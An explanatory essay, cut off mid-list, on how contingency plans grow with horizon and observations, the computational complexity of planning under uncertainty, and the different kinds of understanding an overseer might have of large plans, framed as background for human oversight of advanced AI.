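# Human limits in understanding large plans and systems, and what they mean for overseeing advanced AI

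## What a contingency plan is and what it means to understand one

A contingency plan gives an action for each thing the planner might observe along the way, whereas an ordinary list of steps gives one fixed sequence. Hospitals and armies keep such plans, and computers work them out for robots and spacecraft. Each added stage multiplies the situations a complete plan must cover, so the plan soon becomes too long for anyone to read. People have a similar difficulty with large software, living cells and AI models, which they build or study a piece at a time and seldom understand as a whole. This matters for overseeing advanced AI because a supervisor may have to approve or stop something too big to read.

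*Planning and Acting in the Real World*, a lecture by Lascarides for students at Edinburgh, gives a contingency plan small enough to fit on a slide. The task is to make a table and a chair the same colour, given two cans of paint. The painter first looks at both pieces of furniture and stops if they match. Otherwise, she opens the cans and looks inside. If the paint in one can matches one piece, she paints the other piece from that can. If neither can matches either piece, she paints both pieces from a single can.

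### A journey with two possible delays

A traveller has an appointment in a city at 11.45 and must change at a junction town. She can reach the junction by train or by coach, and go on by bus or by taxi. Either leg may run late. These are the times at which she would arrive in the city:

| How she reaches the junction | Bus, no delay | Bus, delayed | Taxi, no delay | Taxi, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
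| Train on time (10.00) | 11.00 | 11.40 | 10.30 | 10.50 |
| Train late (10.40) | 11.40 | 12.20 | 11.10 | 11.30 |
| Coach on time (10.20) | 11.20 | 12.00 | 10.50 | 11.10 |
| Coach late (11.10) | 12.10 | 12.50 | 11.40 | 12.00 |

The same information can be drawn as a tree. *Toward the cognitive modeling of dynamic decision making* (Deng, Kellen and Hotaling, 2026) uses the standard names for its parts. A decision node is a point where the planner chooses, a chance node is a point where something outside the planner's control determines what happens next, and an outcome node is an end. The journey begins at a decision node, with the traveller at home choosing between train and coach. Each choice leads to a chance node, on time or late. The traveller can therefore reach the junction in four ways, each with its own decision node, bus or taxi. Each of the resulting eight options leads to another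 chance node. The tree has five decision nodes, ten chance nodes and sixteen outcomes, the same shape as the larger trees that Deng and colleagues showed their experimental participants. The plan's horizon, the number of actions it covers, is two.

That tree represents the whole problem, and a plan is part of it. According to Lascarides, a plan keeps one action at each decision node and every outcome at each chance node, and every remaining branch must end with the goal achieved. The plan has to cover every outcome because the traveller can choose her actions but can't control the delays.

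One plan that passes is to take the train, then the bus if the train was on time or a taxi if it was late. Her contingency tree is this plan drawn out in full, with a separate branch for every possible course of events. At the first decision node she takes the train. The chance node after it has two branches. If the train is on time, she takes the bus at the next decision node, and after a final chance node she arrives at 11.00 or 11.40. If the train is late, she takes a taxi at the next decision node, and after a final chance node she arrives at 11.10 or 11.30. The tree has three decision nodes, three chance nodes and four courses of events, and she is in time in all four.

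She can find this plan by backward induction, which means settling the last choices first. After a late train, only the taxi is safe. After a late coach, no option is safe, so she can rule out the coach without considering it further. Two of the eight contingency plans open to her never fail, this one and one that takes a taxi whether or not the train is late. The second needs no observation. Meuleau and Smith (2012), in *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning*, call such an unbranching sequence a conformant plan. Looking at the clock at the junction saves the traveller the taxi fare on days when the train runs on time.

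### Planners with limited time and memory

She could decide everything at home because her problem had only sixteen endings. Leonard Savage, the statistician who founded Bayesian decision theory (the theory of choosing by weighing each outcome by its probability), knew that such problems are unusual. His son's essay *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) quotes two proverbs that Savage contrasted: "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it." Savage's theory made the first proverb exact, but he conceded that it was "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic that way. He therefore limited the theory to "small worlds." In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) explains a small world as one where a person can examine in advance every bridge she might have to cross. In a larger world, Binmore argues, she will presumably think hardest about the likely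 events, and she would be foolish not to think again if something she hadn't properly explored happens.

Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* included the planner's own limits in its theory of choice. The textbook "economic man" has to assign a value to every possible outcome, rank all of them consistently and know their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when a choice is complex. He allowed that the unconscious might be a better calculator than the conscious mind, but he preferred a theory of choosers with limited knowledge and ability. Such a chooser is now called a bounded agent, meaning a reasoner, human or machine, with limited time, memory and computing power.

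Simon's example is a person selling a house who receives offers day by day and must take or refuse each before seeing the next. He derived the best rule, which is to refuse any offer below what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Suppose that one offer comes on each of three days, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and that the seller must accept whatever comes on the third. The third day is then worth $15,000 on average, so on the second day she should turn down $12,000. That makes the position at the start of the second day worth $16,000 (the average of $15,000, $15,000 and $18,000), so on the first day she should turn down even $15,000. This is backward induction again. It requires the probabilities of all the later offers, which a real seller hardly ever has. Simon's seller instead starts with a high price, adjusts it as offers come in, and accepts the first offer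 that meets it.

Simon soon named this behaviour "satisficing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* defines it as searching through options until one meets a threshold set in advance, called the aspiration level. In the 1955 paper, however, this level rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a persistent searcher is unlikely to end with nothing.

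Many economists have replied that satisficing is still maximising, once the time and effort of thinking are counted. That reply works when the chooser knows how much time and effort thinking will take. Simon answered that choosers generally don't know this. He seems to be right about planning, because a planner usually can't tell how much looking further down a branch would help without doing it.

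Simon tested how much work satisficing could save in two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations. He took a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, searched for replies that would spoil it, and tried another move if he found one. By his rough estimate, this left fewer than a hundred lines to examine in each position. The method requires the player to recognise a won position on sight, and it doesn't guarantee that the chosen move is the best one.

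As chess suggests, a problem can be solvable in principle but intractable, meaning that the time or memory needed to solve it outgrows any realistic supply as the problem grows. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, puts the age of the universe at about 4.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> milliseconds. If every item added to a problem doubles the work, seventy items take more steps than that. A faster computer can handle only a few more items. The traveller's problem has an intractable relative, the Canadian traveller problem, in which snow may block any of many roads and the driver learns of a blockage only on reaching it. Computer scientists have proved that planning well for it is at least as hard as a whole class of problems for which they know no fast general method.

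Such results concern the worst case, and Mole is careful about what to conclude from them. Certain questions about Tetris are intractable by this standard, but the proof uses sequences of blocks designed to be hard. It doesn't show how well a person can do with the random sequences of an actual game. Small instances of a hard problem can also be easy. Checking a set of sentences for contradictions is feasible when the set is small enough to hold in one's head, though it may be hopeless when the set is large.

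### Four kinds of understanding, and checking

An official who signs off a plan and says she understands it could mean that she can survey it, explain it, predict what it will do, or repair or redirect it. Surveying a plan means holding the whole in view at once and seeing how the parts fit together. Explaining it means being able to say what any given part does and why it is there. Predicting means knowing what the plan or system will do in a given situation. Repairing or redirecting it means getting it working again after a fault, or getting it to work towards something else. Philosophers don't agree on which ability constitutes understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* lists rival theories that tie understanding to explanation, knowledge of causes, know-how, or the ability to manipulate a representation. An overseer doesn't need to settle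 that dispute, but she does need to know that someone can have one of these abilities without the others.

The central heating of a rented house shows how someone can have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A tenant of ten years can predict the system better than anyone. She knows that the back bedroom stays cold until nine and that the boiler cuts out in a hard frost, but she can't name any of the valves. The engineer who comes out in January has never seen the house and doesn't know when the back bedroom warms up, yet he restores the heat within an hour by replacing the part that usually fails on that model. The landlord can look up the purpose of any component in the manual but has never managed to picture how the circuits join. His daughter once saw the installer's one-page diagram and remembers the whole layout, though she can't explain why the pipe goes round the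 chimney. A visitor with a thermometer can confirm that the living room is at 20 degrees, which is all the lease requires, without knowing any of this.

The visitor is checking that a result is right, which is separate from all four kinds of understanding. Mole illustrates the difference with a jigsaw. Finding the arrangement may take a painstaking search, but anyone can see at a glance whether the finished puzzle fits. Mathematicians have long made the same distinction for proofs. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, quote Henri Poincaré's remark that most readers want to know not only that each step is correct but also why the steps come in this order and no other. In their own account, a person understands a proof when she can reconstruct the plan behind it. She must recover the tree of aims and sub-aims and be able to reproduce for herself the reasoning that broke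 each aim into smaller ones.

One of their examples is a short proof that *n*² + 3*n* is even for every whole number *n*. The proof treats even and odd *n* separately. If *n* = 2*k*, the expression equals 2(2*k*² + 3*k*); if *n* = 2*k* + 1, it equals 2(2*k*² + 5*k* + 2). A reader can confirm both lines of algebra without knowing why the proof has two cases. A clerk could check the traveller's plan in the same way, by comparing four arrival times with 11.45, and approve it. But if the taxi firm closed, the clerk would not know what to do, because those times don't show what the taxi was for.

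*The surveyability of mathematical proof* (Bassler, 2006) distinguishes local surveyability, roughly being able to follow each part, from global surveyability, roughly being able to take in the whole. A reader may be able to follow every step of a very long proof but be unable to take in the whole. People often survey a large thing through a small stand-in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of using a street map to grasp how a district is laid out. The map has to be accurate, however, and somebody has to have checked it against the streets.

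The same encyclopedia entry cites the philosopher Henk de Regt's argument that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, have a strong feeling of understanding. Asking people whether they understand something is therefore an unreliable test. A better test is to ask them for an explanation or a forecast, or to break something and see whether they can fix it.

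### Oversight and size

In oversight, people judge, approve, correct or stop what a system does, and these jobs require different abilities. Approving the traveller's plan takes four comparisons with a clock, but correcting it requires knowing how to repair it, and stopping a system before it does harm requires predicting the harm early enough to act. Size affects all of these jobs because the overseer is also a bounded agent. Her hours are fixed, and the amount she can keep in mind at once is nearly fixed, but a journey of ten stages with two outcomes at each has 1,024 possible courses of events, compared with four for the traveller's.

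Meuleau and Smith, writing about NASA's daily plans for a Mars rover, give three reasons for keeping the plans simple. First, scientists and operations staff must be able to understand and modify them. Second, each plan must go through detailed simulation of factors such as power and temperature, and there is little time for this. Third, the rover has limited storage and a limited radio link. Only the first reason concerns human understanding. The second is about checking, and it would still apply if the staff could read plans of any length.

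Their remedy is to cap the number of points at which a plan may branch and to search for the best plan under that cap. With a cap of zero, the traveller must always take the taxi. A cap of one lets her save the fare when the train is on time, and a higher cap doesn't improve her plan. Meuleau and Smith point out, though, that this search can be harder than the search for a full plan with every branch. A planner who may check her situation only once or twice will often be unsure what it is, and the best action under that doubt may differ from the best action in each possible situation. Limiting branches to make a plan readable can therefore require more computation.

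Evidence on how far bounded people and machines get in practice is uneven. Theorems about planning establish what no method can do in the worst case on any ordinary computer, but not how hard the usual cases are. Laboratory experiments can isolate a single cause, but only on small problems. Deng and colleagues' largest trees had sixteen outcomes, and their fifty participants came from one university's pool. Accident reports and software records come from full-size systems, but researchers can't rerun events with, for example, a shorter manual to find out whether its length was to blame. Researchers who take apart a computer chip of known design can check their conclusions against that design, which biologists studying a cell mostly cannot do. Trials of checking methods, such as debates between AI systems in front of a human judge, show how well a weak checker does on questions the experimenters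 can already answer, but an overseer of advanced AI will also face questions whose answers nobody knows.

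## Theory: how fast contingency plans grow

The traveller's contingency tree has three decision nodes, one at home and one for each thing she might find at the junction. Larger trees follow the same pattern. Suppose that any of *o* different observations can follow each action, and that the plan covers *H* actions. The tree has one decision node for the first action, *o* for the second, *o*² for the third, and so on up to *o*<sup>*H*−1</sup> for the last. Call the total *N*. Multiplying *N* by *o* moves every term one place along, so subtracting *N* from *oN* cancels everything except *o*<sup>*H*</sup> − 1. Therefore

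*N* = (*o*<sup>*H*</sup> − 1) / (*o* − 1).

With two possible observations after each action, the tree grows like this:

| Horizon | Decision nodes | Reading time at one node a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 34 years |

These times assume the person never sleeps. Someone who reads twice as fast can cover a plan one action longer in the same time. With ten possible observations after each action, plans grow faster, and a six-action plan has 111,111 decision nodes.

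The number of plans grows much faster than the size of any one of them. If the planner has *a* actions to choose from at every node, she can fill in a tree of *N* nodes in *a*<sup>*N*</sup> ways. For the traveller this is 2³, or eight plans. With three actions, three observations and a horizon of three, the tree has 13 nodes and there are 3<sup>13</sup> = 1,594,323 plans. Extending the horizon to four brings the tree to 40 nodes and the number of plans to about 10<sup>19</sup>. This growth is doubly exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon.

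A planner doesn't have to compare whole plans one by one. It can use backward induction to settle each decision separately, or use other shortcuts. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2007), in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, planned for teams whose members can't tell one another what they have seen. They treated a plan as a selection from all the possible sequences of actions and observations. In the example with 1,594,323 plans, there are only 273 such sequences, and each plan uses 13 of them. On one standard test problem with a horizon of four, their method took 72 seconds, while the only earlier method that could solve it took a few hours. The faster search didn't shorten the plan, because the tree stayed the same size.

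A tree has a separate node for every history, even when two histories lead to the same situation. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) compares the tree with a table that gives one action for each situation at each stage. Such a table is enough if the planner can always see which situation she is in. With 50 situations and 20 stages, it has 1,000 entries, while the tree may have a million nodes. But each additional yes/no fact about the world doubles the number of situations, and so doubles the size of the table.

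### Ginsberg's argument against universal plans

A universal plan gives an action for every situation that could arise. Marcel Schoppers, who coined the term, hoped to give a robot a complete one. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that this was impractical even if working out the entries took no effort, because the plan's description would be too large. He required each entry to be an action the robot could carry out at once, which ruled out entries such as "think about it and decide."

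The robot in his argument has *n* yes/no sensors. Ginsberg assumed that the sensors are independent, so every combination of readings can occur, and that together they are enough to determine the right action. The plan must then cover 2<sup>*n*</sup> situations. In the simplest case, the robot only decides whether to act, so each situation has two possible entries and there are 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> different universal plans. For ten sensors this is 2<sup>1,024</sup>, a number with 309 digits. If the robot has *a* switches that it can turn on or off, the number of plans is (2<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup>.

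Ginsberg then counted the circuits that could store such a plan. Each gate in a circuit takes two yes/no inputs and produces one yes/no output, so there are 16 types of gate. Describing a circuit of *g* gates means choosing a type for each gate and a signal source for each of the 2*g* gate inputs and each of the *a* switches. Each source can be any of the *g* gates or *n* sensors. There are therefore at most 16<sup>*g*</sup>(*g* + *n*)<sup>2*g*+*a*</sup> circuits of that size.

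Each circuit can carry out only one plan, so if there are fewer circuits of a given size than plans, some plans need a larger circuit. With ten sensors and one switch, the formula gives fewer circuits than plans for sizes up to 62 gates, and at least as many at 63. Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates needed is "on the order of" 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

That estimate is too high. His own formula leads to about 2<sup>*n*</sup>/2*n*. It also counts each circuit many times, once for every ordering of its *g* gates. *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004) corrects for this by dividing by the number of orderings, which gives about 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*. In the ten-sensor example, the same correction raises the minimum from 63 gates to about 85, still far below 1,024.

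The tighter bound predates Ginsberg's article. Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) dealt with networks of switches, and Jukna (2012), in *Our Adversary*, credits Shannon with the bound of about 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* for them. Oleg Lupanov later showed that a circuit of roughly this size is always enough for one yes/no decision. For thirty sensors, the corrected figure is about 36 million gates, whereas Ginsberg's would be over a billion. Ginsberg's practical conclusion still holds, since each new sensor nearly doubles the circuit.

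Settling for a roughly correct plan doesn't help much either. *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) extends the counting argument to circuits whose answers only correlate with the right ones. Accepting a correlation of one tenth cuts the required circuit size by a factor of about 100, but adding seven sensors brings it back up.

The weak point of this counting argument is that nearly all of the 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> plans look as if someone had filled in the table by tossing a coin, and nobody wants a plan like that. "Evacuate if at least three of the thirty smoke detectors are on" is one sentence, though its table has more than a billion rows. This plan depends only on how many inputs are "yes", and Jukna points out that only 2<sup>*n*+1</sup> yes/no functions have that property. With ten inputs, that is 2,048 functions out of 2<sup>1,024</sup>. The useful plans may all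 belong to similarly tiny fractions of the total.

A table can have a compact representation even if it isn't repetitive. *Choosing What to Observe* (2026) describes problems in which the table must contain 2<sup>*n*</sup> different entries, yet a circuit whose size is proportional to *n* generates all of them. Proving that a particular plan is incompressible is also surprisingly hard. Mathematicians knew that almost every function needs an enormous circuit, but according to *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021), the best lower bound then known for an explicitly specified function was barely above 3*n* gates.

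Ginsberg accepted that useful plans might be special, but thought Schoppers had to show that they were. One of his examples was a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 362,880 arrangements, and sensors that report which blocks have nothing on top are little help. Nils Nilsson had written a short universal plan for this task, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was already in place.

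In another example, a baby keeps moving the first block while Ginsberg fetches the second. Ginsberg might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the best choice may depend on whose baby it is. These examples are good evidence that the right action can depend on many facts at once, but weaker evidence that no short rule describes how it depends on them.

Ginsberg himself noticed that the counting argument seems to apply equally to machines that think before they act, since a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. He replied that people can evidently solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that programs might imitate them. But Beame and Sabharwal cite a theorem that any program that finishes in *T* steps can be converted into circuits of about *T* log *T* gates. A planner that quickly found the right action in every situation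 would therefore amount to a compact universal plan. So the argument doesn't favour planning over looking up actions, because it shows that neither can work quickly in a world without regularities.

In the end, Ginsberg claimed only that it was impractical to prepare a response to every situation. He had no objection to preparing for "all the reasonably likely contingencies", or even the vaguely likely ones, and replanning when something else happened.

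### How hard it is to find a plan

Even when a short plan exists, finding it may be intractable. Rintanen's *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (2004) examines how hard it is to determine whether any plan is certain to reach a goal. The planner receives a short description of the world, consisting of *n* yes/no facts and rules for what each action does to them. Liberatore's *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) illustrates how compact such descriptions can be with ten coins that a person can toss one at a time. Ten short rules describe this world completely, but a full list of the probabilities that each toss turns one arrangement of the coins into another has over ten million entries.

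Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes by the time or memory that the hardest cases require as the description gets longer. A requirement is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the description's length, such as its square or cube. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Rintanen's article completed this picture:

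| What the planner faces | Complete for | What is enough to solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Known start, predictable actions | PSPACE | Polynomial memory |
| Unpredictable actions, everything visible | EXP | Exponential time |
| Unpredictable actions, nothing visible | EXPSPACE | Exponential memory |
| Unpredictable actions, some things visible | 2-EXP | Doubly exponential time |

The first row is classical planning, where a plan is a plain list of actions but can still be extremely long. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) notes that the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with *d* disks takes at least 2<sup>*d*</sup> − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575, the same numbers as for the contingency trees above, though nothing in the puzzle is uncertain.

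A computer can nevertheless find out whether such a plan exists using little memory and without ever storing the whole plan. Rintanen (2016) describes the method in *Computational Complexity of Automated Planning and Scheduling*. The computer picks a possible halfway situation and checks whether half the steps can lead from the start to that situation, and the other half from there to the goal. It checks each half in the same way, splitting again until only single steps remain. It needs to store only one halfway point at a time for each level of splitting, and a plan of 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps has only *n* levels. The search can still take exponential time because the computer may have to try a huge number of halfway points.

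If actions have unpredictable results, the plan has to cover every outcome, as the traveller's did. Backward induction can solve such a problem by listing all 2<sup>*n*</sup> situations in a table and working backwards from the goal, marking each situation where some action leads only to situations already marked. The work grows with the number of situations, so it is exponential in *n*. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method exists for EXP-complete problems. As of 2016 they had no such proof for PSPACE-complete problems, though nearly everyone expected one to be possible.

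A planner who can't see the situation has to keep track of her belief state, the set of situations she might be in. Each situation is either in the set or not, so 2<sup>*n*</sup> situations give 2<sup>2<sup>*n*</sup></sup> belief states:

| Yes/no facts | Situations | Belief states |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,294,967,296 |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

If nothing is visible, the plan has nothing to branch on. It is a conformant plan, a list of steps like the traveller's "train, then taxi". A person could read each step easily, but the list has to work from every situation in the starting set, and it may pass through an enormous number of belief states. Writing down just one belief state takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> yes/no entries, so the halfway method still works but needs exponential memory. As far as anyone knows, a conformant plan is harder to find than a branching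 plan for the case where everything is visible, even though its form is simpler.

When the planner can see some things but not others, both difficulties apply. She has to work backwards through doubly exponentially many belief states, and Rintanen proved that the hardest cases require doubly exponential time. If actions are predictable and only the starting situation is uncertain, the problem's complexity drops back to EXPSPACE, because each observation only divides the existing possibilities among the branches and no action creates new ones.

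All of these results are about plans that are certain to succeed. For such plans, the exact probabilities don't matter, so the number of belief states is finite. Suppose instead that the planner can see nothing and asks whether some sequence of actions, of any length, succeeds with a probability of at least 90 per cent. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always answer it. The planner's belief now assigns a probability to each situation, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs. A longer sequence might always do slightly better, so in general there is no length at which the planner can safely stop searching.

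Limiting the horizon removes this problem. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk report in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that when everything is visible and the horizon is polynomial, the complexity of planning drops from EXP to PSPACE. The computer can follow one branch to its end, record the result and reuse the memory for the next. With a horizon of twenty, it stores about twenty steps and some running totals, while the full tree has a million nodes. It still has to visit every branch, so the limit saves memory more than time.

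Littman and colleagues list the complexity as EXPSPACE for problems with a short description where only some things are visible, even with a polynomial horizon. This appears to be out of date, since *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) cites a theorem from 2000 that puts this case in PSPACE as well. The same memory-saving idea explains why, and *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) applies it to a related problem by guessing a plan one action at a time and keeping only the plan's expected results.

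### Finding a plan, writing it down and evaluating it

Littman and colleagues objected that knowing a plan exists is little use if every plan that works is too long to write down. They therefore considered only plans no longer than the problem's description. They asked how hard it is to find such a plan, and how hard it is to evaluate one already written.

In their example, a builder wants to make a sandcastle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time. Building the castle works half the time if there is a moat and a quarter of the time if there isn't. Consider the plan "dig, dig, build". Two digs produce a moat with probability 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375. A contingency plan does slightly better. The builder digs until there is a moat, gives up after three attempts, and then builds. The chance of a moat rises to 7/8 and the chance of a castle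 to 0.46875, and she digs 1.75 times on average instead of twice.

These sums are easy because the sandcastle world has only two yes/no facts. In general, evaluating even a plain list of actions is complete for the complexity class PP. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether the answer is "yes" for more than half of an exponentially long list of cases.

Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, prove this with a plan that takes the same action twice. The first time, the action sets *n* facts at random. The second time, it reaches the goal if those facts satisfy a certain logical formula. To find the exact chance of success, someone has to know how many of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings satisfy the formula, and with thirty facts there are over a billion settings. A supervisor can read the whole plan at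 a glance and still be unable to predict how well it will work, because all the complexity is in the world the plan acts on.

Simulation partly solves this problem. Littman and colleagues point out that a computer can easily generate one random course of events from a short description. Ten thousand simulated runs will usually give the chance of success to within one percentage point, which is good enough for many decisions. But if a disaster has one chance in 100,000 of happening in each run, there is about a 90% chance that it won't occur in any of the 10,000. Staff who test a rover's daily plan by simulation can therefore be confident about its ordinary performance while knowing very little about its rare failures.

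Plans with loops are harder to evaluate. "Dig and build until there is a castle" fits on one line and is certain to succeed eventually, but evaluating looping plans in general is PSPACE-complete.

Finding a short plan combines the two tasks, since the planner has to guess a plan and then evaluate it. Whether a limit on length makes the search easier depends on how the problem is described. If the description is short, the limit moves the problem from EXP, or PSPACE if the horizon is polynomial, to a class within PSPACE. If the description lists every situation separately, the limit makes the search harder, moving it from polynomial time to complete for NP, the class of problems where a proposed solution is quick to check but may be slow to find. This fits Meuleau and Smith's warning that a cap on branches can require more computation.

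The length of a plan is separate from the difficulty of finding it. Liberatore illustrates this with the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can answer it for every program, although the answer is only yes or no. He also proved that some problems with short descriptions have no compact optimal plan, even if the plan is a circuit that computes each action on demand.

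Liberatore's proof assumes that the "polynomial hierarchy" of complexity classes doesn't collapse, which most researchers believe but no one has proved. It also concerns only optimal plans, so a slightly worse plan might be much shorter. But it goes further than Ginsberg's argument in one respect, because it applies to problems that a person could write down in full, while most of the arbitrary tables Ginsberg counted don't correspond to any problem a person could state.

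### What worst-case results leave open

These results, like the one about Tetris, concern the hardest cases. To prove his 2-EXP result, Rintanen designed planning problems that imitate a computer with an exponentially long memory, and he used the planner's uncertainty to represent the contents of that memory. Hospitals and railways don't have problems like that. Rintanen's 2016 tutorial explains why planning and scheduling are often feasible in practice. Real plans are usually short enough to put the problem in NP, and there are good rules of thumb for guessing them. When resources are plentiful, an acceptable plan is often easy to find, and the effort goes into improving it.

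Better information can also make a problem easier. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) points out that one of the classic hardness proofs used problems in which the planner learns nothing about the hidden situation. The paper assumes instead that observations are always at least somewhat informative. A sensor that reports the true situation half the time and a random one otherwise meets this assumption.

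With such sensors, old information gradually stops mattering. Suppose one planner starts with the right probabilities and another treats all situations as equally likely. If both see the same observations, the guaranteed limit on the average gap between their beliefs shrinks by a sixteenth with every step. A plan can therefore use only recent observations and still be nearly optimal. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so the plan is far smaller than a full tree, though still large. Golowich and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture, no polynomial-time method can find near-optimal plans for all problems of this kind.

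*Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* studies search policies that a computer can learn from examples and that are guaranteed to stop. If such a policy solves every task in a family, then every solvable task in that family has a plan of polynomial length. No such policy can solve the Towers of Hanoi for every number of disks, and unless NP equals PSPACE, none can solve every level of the box-pushing game Sokoban. So when one of these policies solves a whole family of tasks, it succeeds partly because the tasks have fairly short plans.

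In the worst case, choosing only the next action and leaving the rest for later takes as much computation as making a complete plan. Rintanen points out that a next action can meet a given standard only if a complete plan that meets it exists, so deciding whether there is such an action also decides whether there is such a plan. Choosing one action at a time does leave less to write and read. With a horizon of twenty and two possible observations at each step, a supervisor would have one action to look at instead of 1,048,575 decision nodes, but she would have to trust that a good continuation existed.

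## Theory: what makes a large plan usable

A planner who can't write out or read a whole contingency tree can leave some of it for later, allow fewer branches, divide the problem into parts, or write a short rule that generates the plan. Each method works on some problems but has drawbacks.

### Leaving parts of the plan for later

Ginsberg wanted agents to prepare for likely events and replan after unlikely ones, as chess players do. In his example, a player plans to attack the opponent's queen, expects it to retreat to a certain square, and has a checkmate ready for that case. If the opponent leaves the queen where it is, the player captures it and assumes she will win somehow. A universal plan would need a prepared answer to every later combination of good and bad moves.

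*AI Magazine* published two replies to Ginsberg in the same 1989 issue, one by Schoppers and one by David Chapman. Schoppers had argued in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* that one universal plan could compactly represent every ordinary plan for reaching a goal. The environment's behaviour would determine which part the robot carried out. Schoppers's reply, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), compared such a plan to a cache, a store of answers worked out in advance that takes up space but saves time when the robot has to act. Schoppers disliked both storing everything and storing nothing, but defended using more storage than Ginsberg wanted.

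*Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) later found that, for stacking *N* blocks, the size of actual universal plans grows only as *N*³, although there are about *N*<sup>*N*</sup> possible arrangements. Doubling the number of blocks therefore makes the plan about eight times as large, while the number of arrangements grows far more. The plans stay this small because their rules use variables. A rule such as "if anything is on top of the block you need, move it to the table" applies to every block, so nobody has to write it separately for each one.

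Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, objected that Ginsberg's counting argument would also prove vision impossible, since a picture has many pixels. Real tasks have regularities that a machine can exploit. To demonstrate this, he spent a day writing Blockhead, a program that solves a harder version of Ginsberg's "fruitcake" problem by copying any stack of lettered blocks. He showed it working with 45 blocks, which have about 10<sup>56</sup> arrangements. The circuit that chose its actions had 152 gates.

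Blockhead uses a few visual markers, which work like fingers on a picture, and keeps no description of the whole scene. It puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy and finds another block with the same letter. It then runs a marker up to the top of whatever is piled on that block and moves the pile to the table, one block at a time. When the block is clear, Blockhead puts it in place, moves the first marker up one block and starts again. It never records which blocks were in the way, so it treats a huge number of arrangements as the same situation.

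The 152 gates don't include the visual system that finds blocks and reads letters, which in Chapman's program took its information directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had already complained that Nilsson's solution relied on special sensors. Chapman has a better defence than Nilsson, though, because finding a block with a particular letter is useful for many tasks, unlike sensing how much of the word is in place, which is useful for only one. Chapman also admitted that Pengi, a more ambitious program that he and Philip Agre had built on the same principles, worked only in its own domain, didn't improve with practice and couldn't cope with some new kinds of situation.

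*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from caches that cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought that both critics accepted this distinction. The remaining dispute was about how regular ordinary tasks are.

The philosopher Michael Bratman had recently argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people also leave things open when they plan. In his account, plans are typically partial, and people fill them in as the time for action approaches. Someone may decide in March to spend August in Scotland without choosing a route or a hotel. The decision is still useful because it gives her questions to settle, such as how to get there, and rules out a course in London that month. She also won't reopen it without a reason, so she doesn't have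 to think about August every day. Bratman saw such plans as a way for people with limited time for thought to coordinate their actions over months and with one another.

In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) contrasted the view of a plan as a program to execute with the view of a plan as a communication, like instructions in ordinary language. Chapman added that a plan for an intelligent user can be much simpler than the activity it describes, because it has to specify only what a sensible user wouldn't do without being told. For example, someone telling a traveller to "change at the junction" doesn't need to explain how to find the right platform.

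Replanning requires time to think when a surprise comes, which is one reason aircrews carry emergency procedures written in advance. It also requires that earlier actions leave good options open. The traveller can't take the coach and rely on replanning, because if it's late, she'll have no safe option. She has to realise this before she leaves home. Anyone who approves a partial plan also accepts whatever later fills its gaps, so they have to trust the person who will fill them.

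### Limiting the branches

Meuleau and Smith kept the whole plan on paper but allowed it only *k* branch points. Their plans are trees without loops. A rover's resources only decrease during the day, so it never returns to exactly the same state, and NASA required plans that were certain to end. The cap can take three forms:

- A general plan has at most *k* branch points, placed anywhere.
- A linear plan has at most *k* branch points along one main line of actions, and its side branches never branch again.
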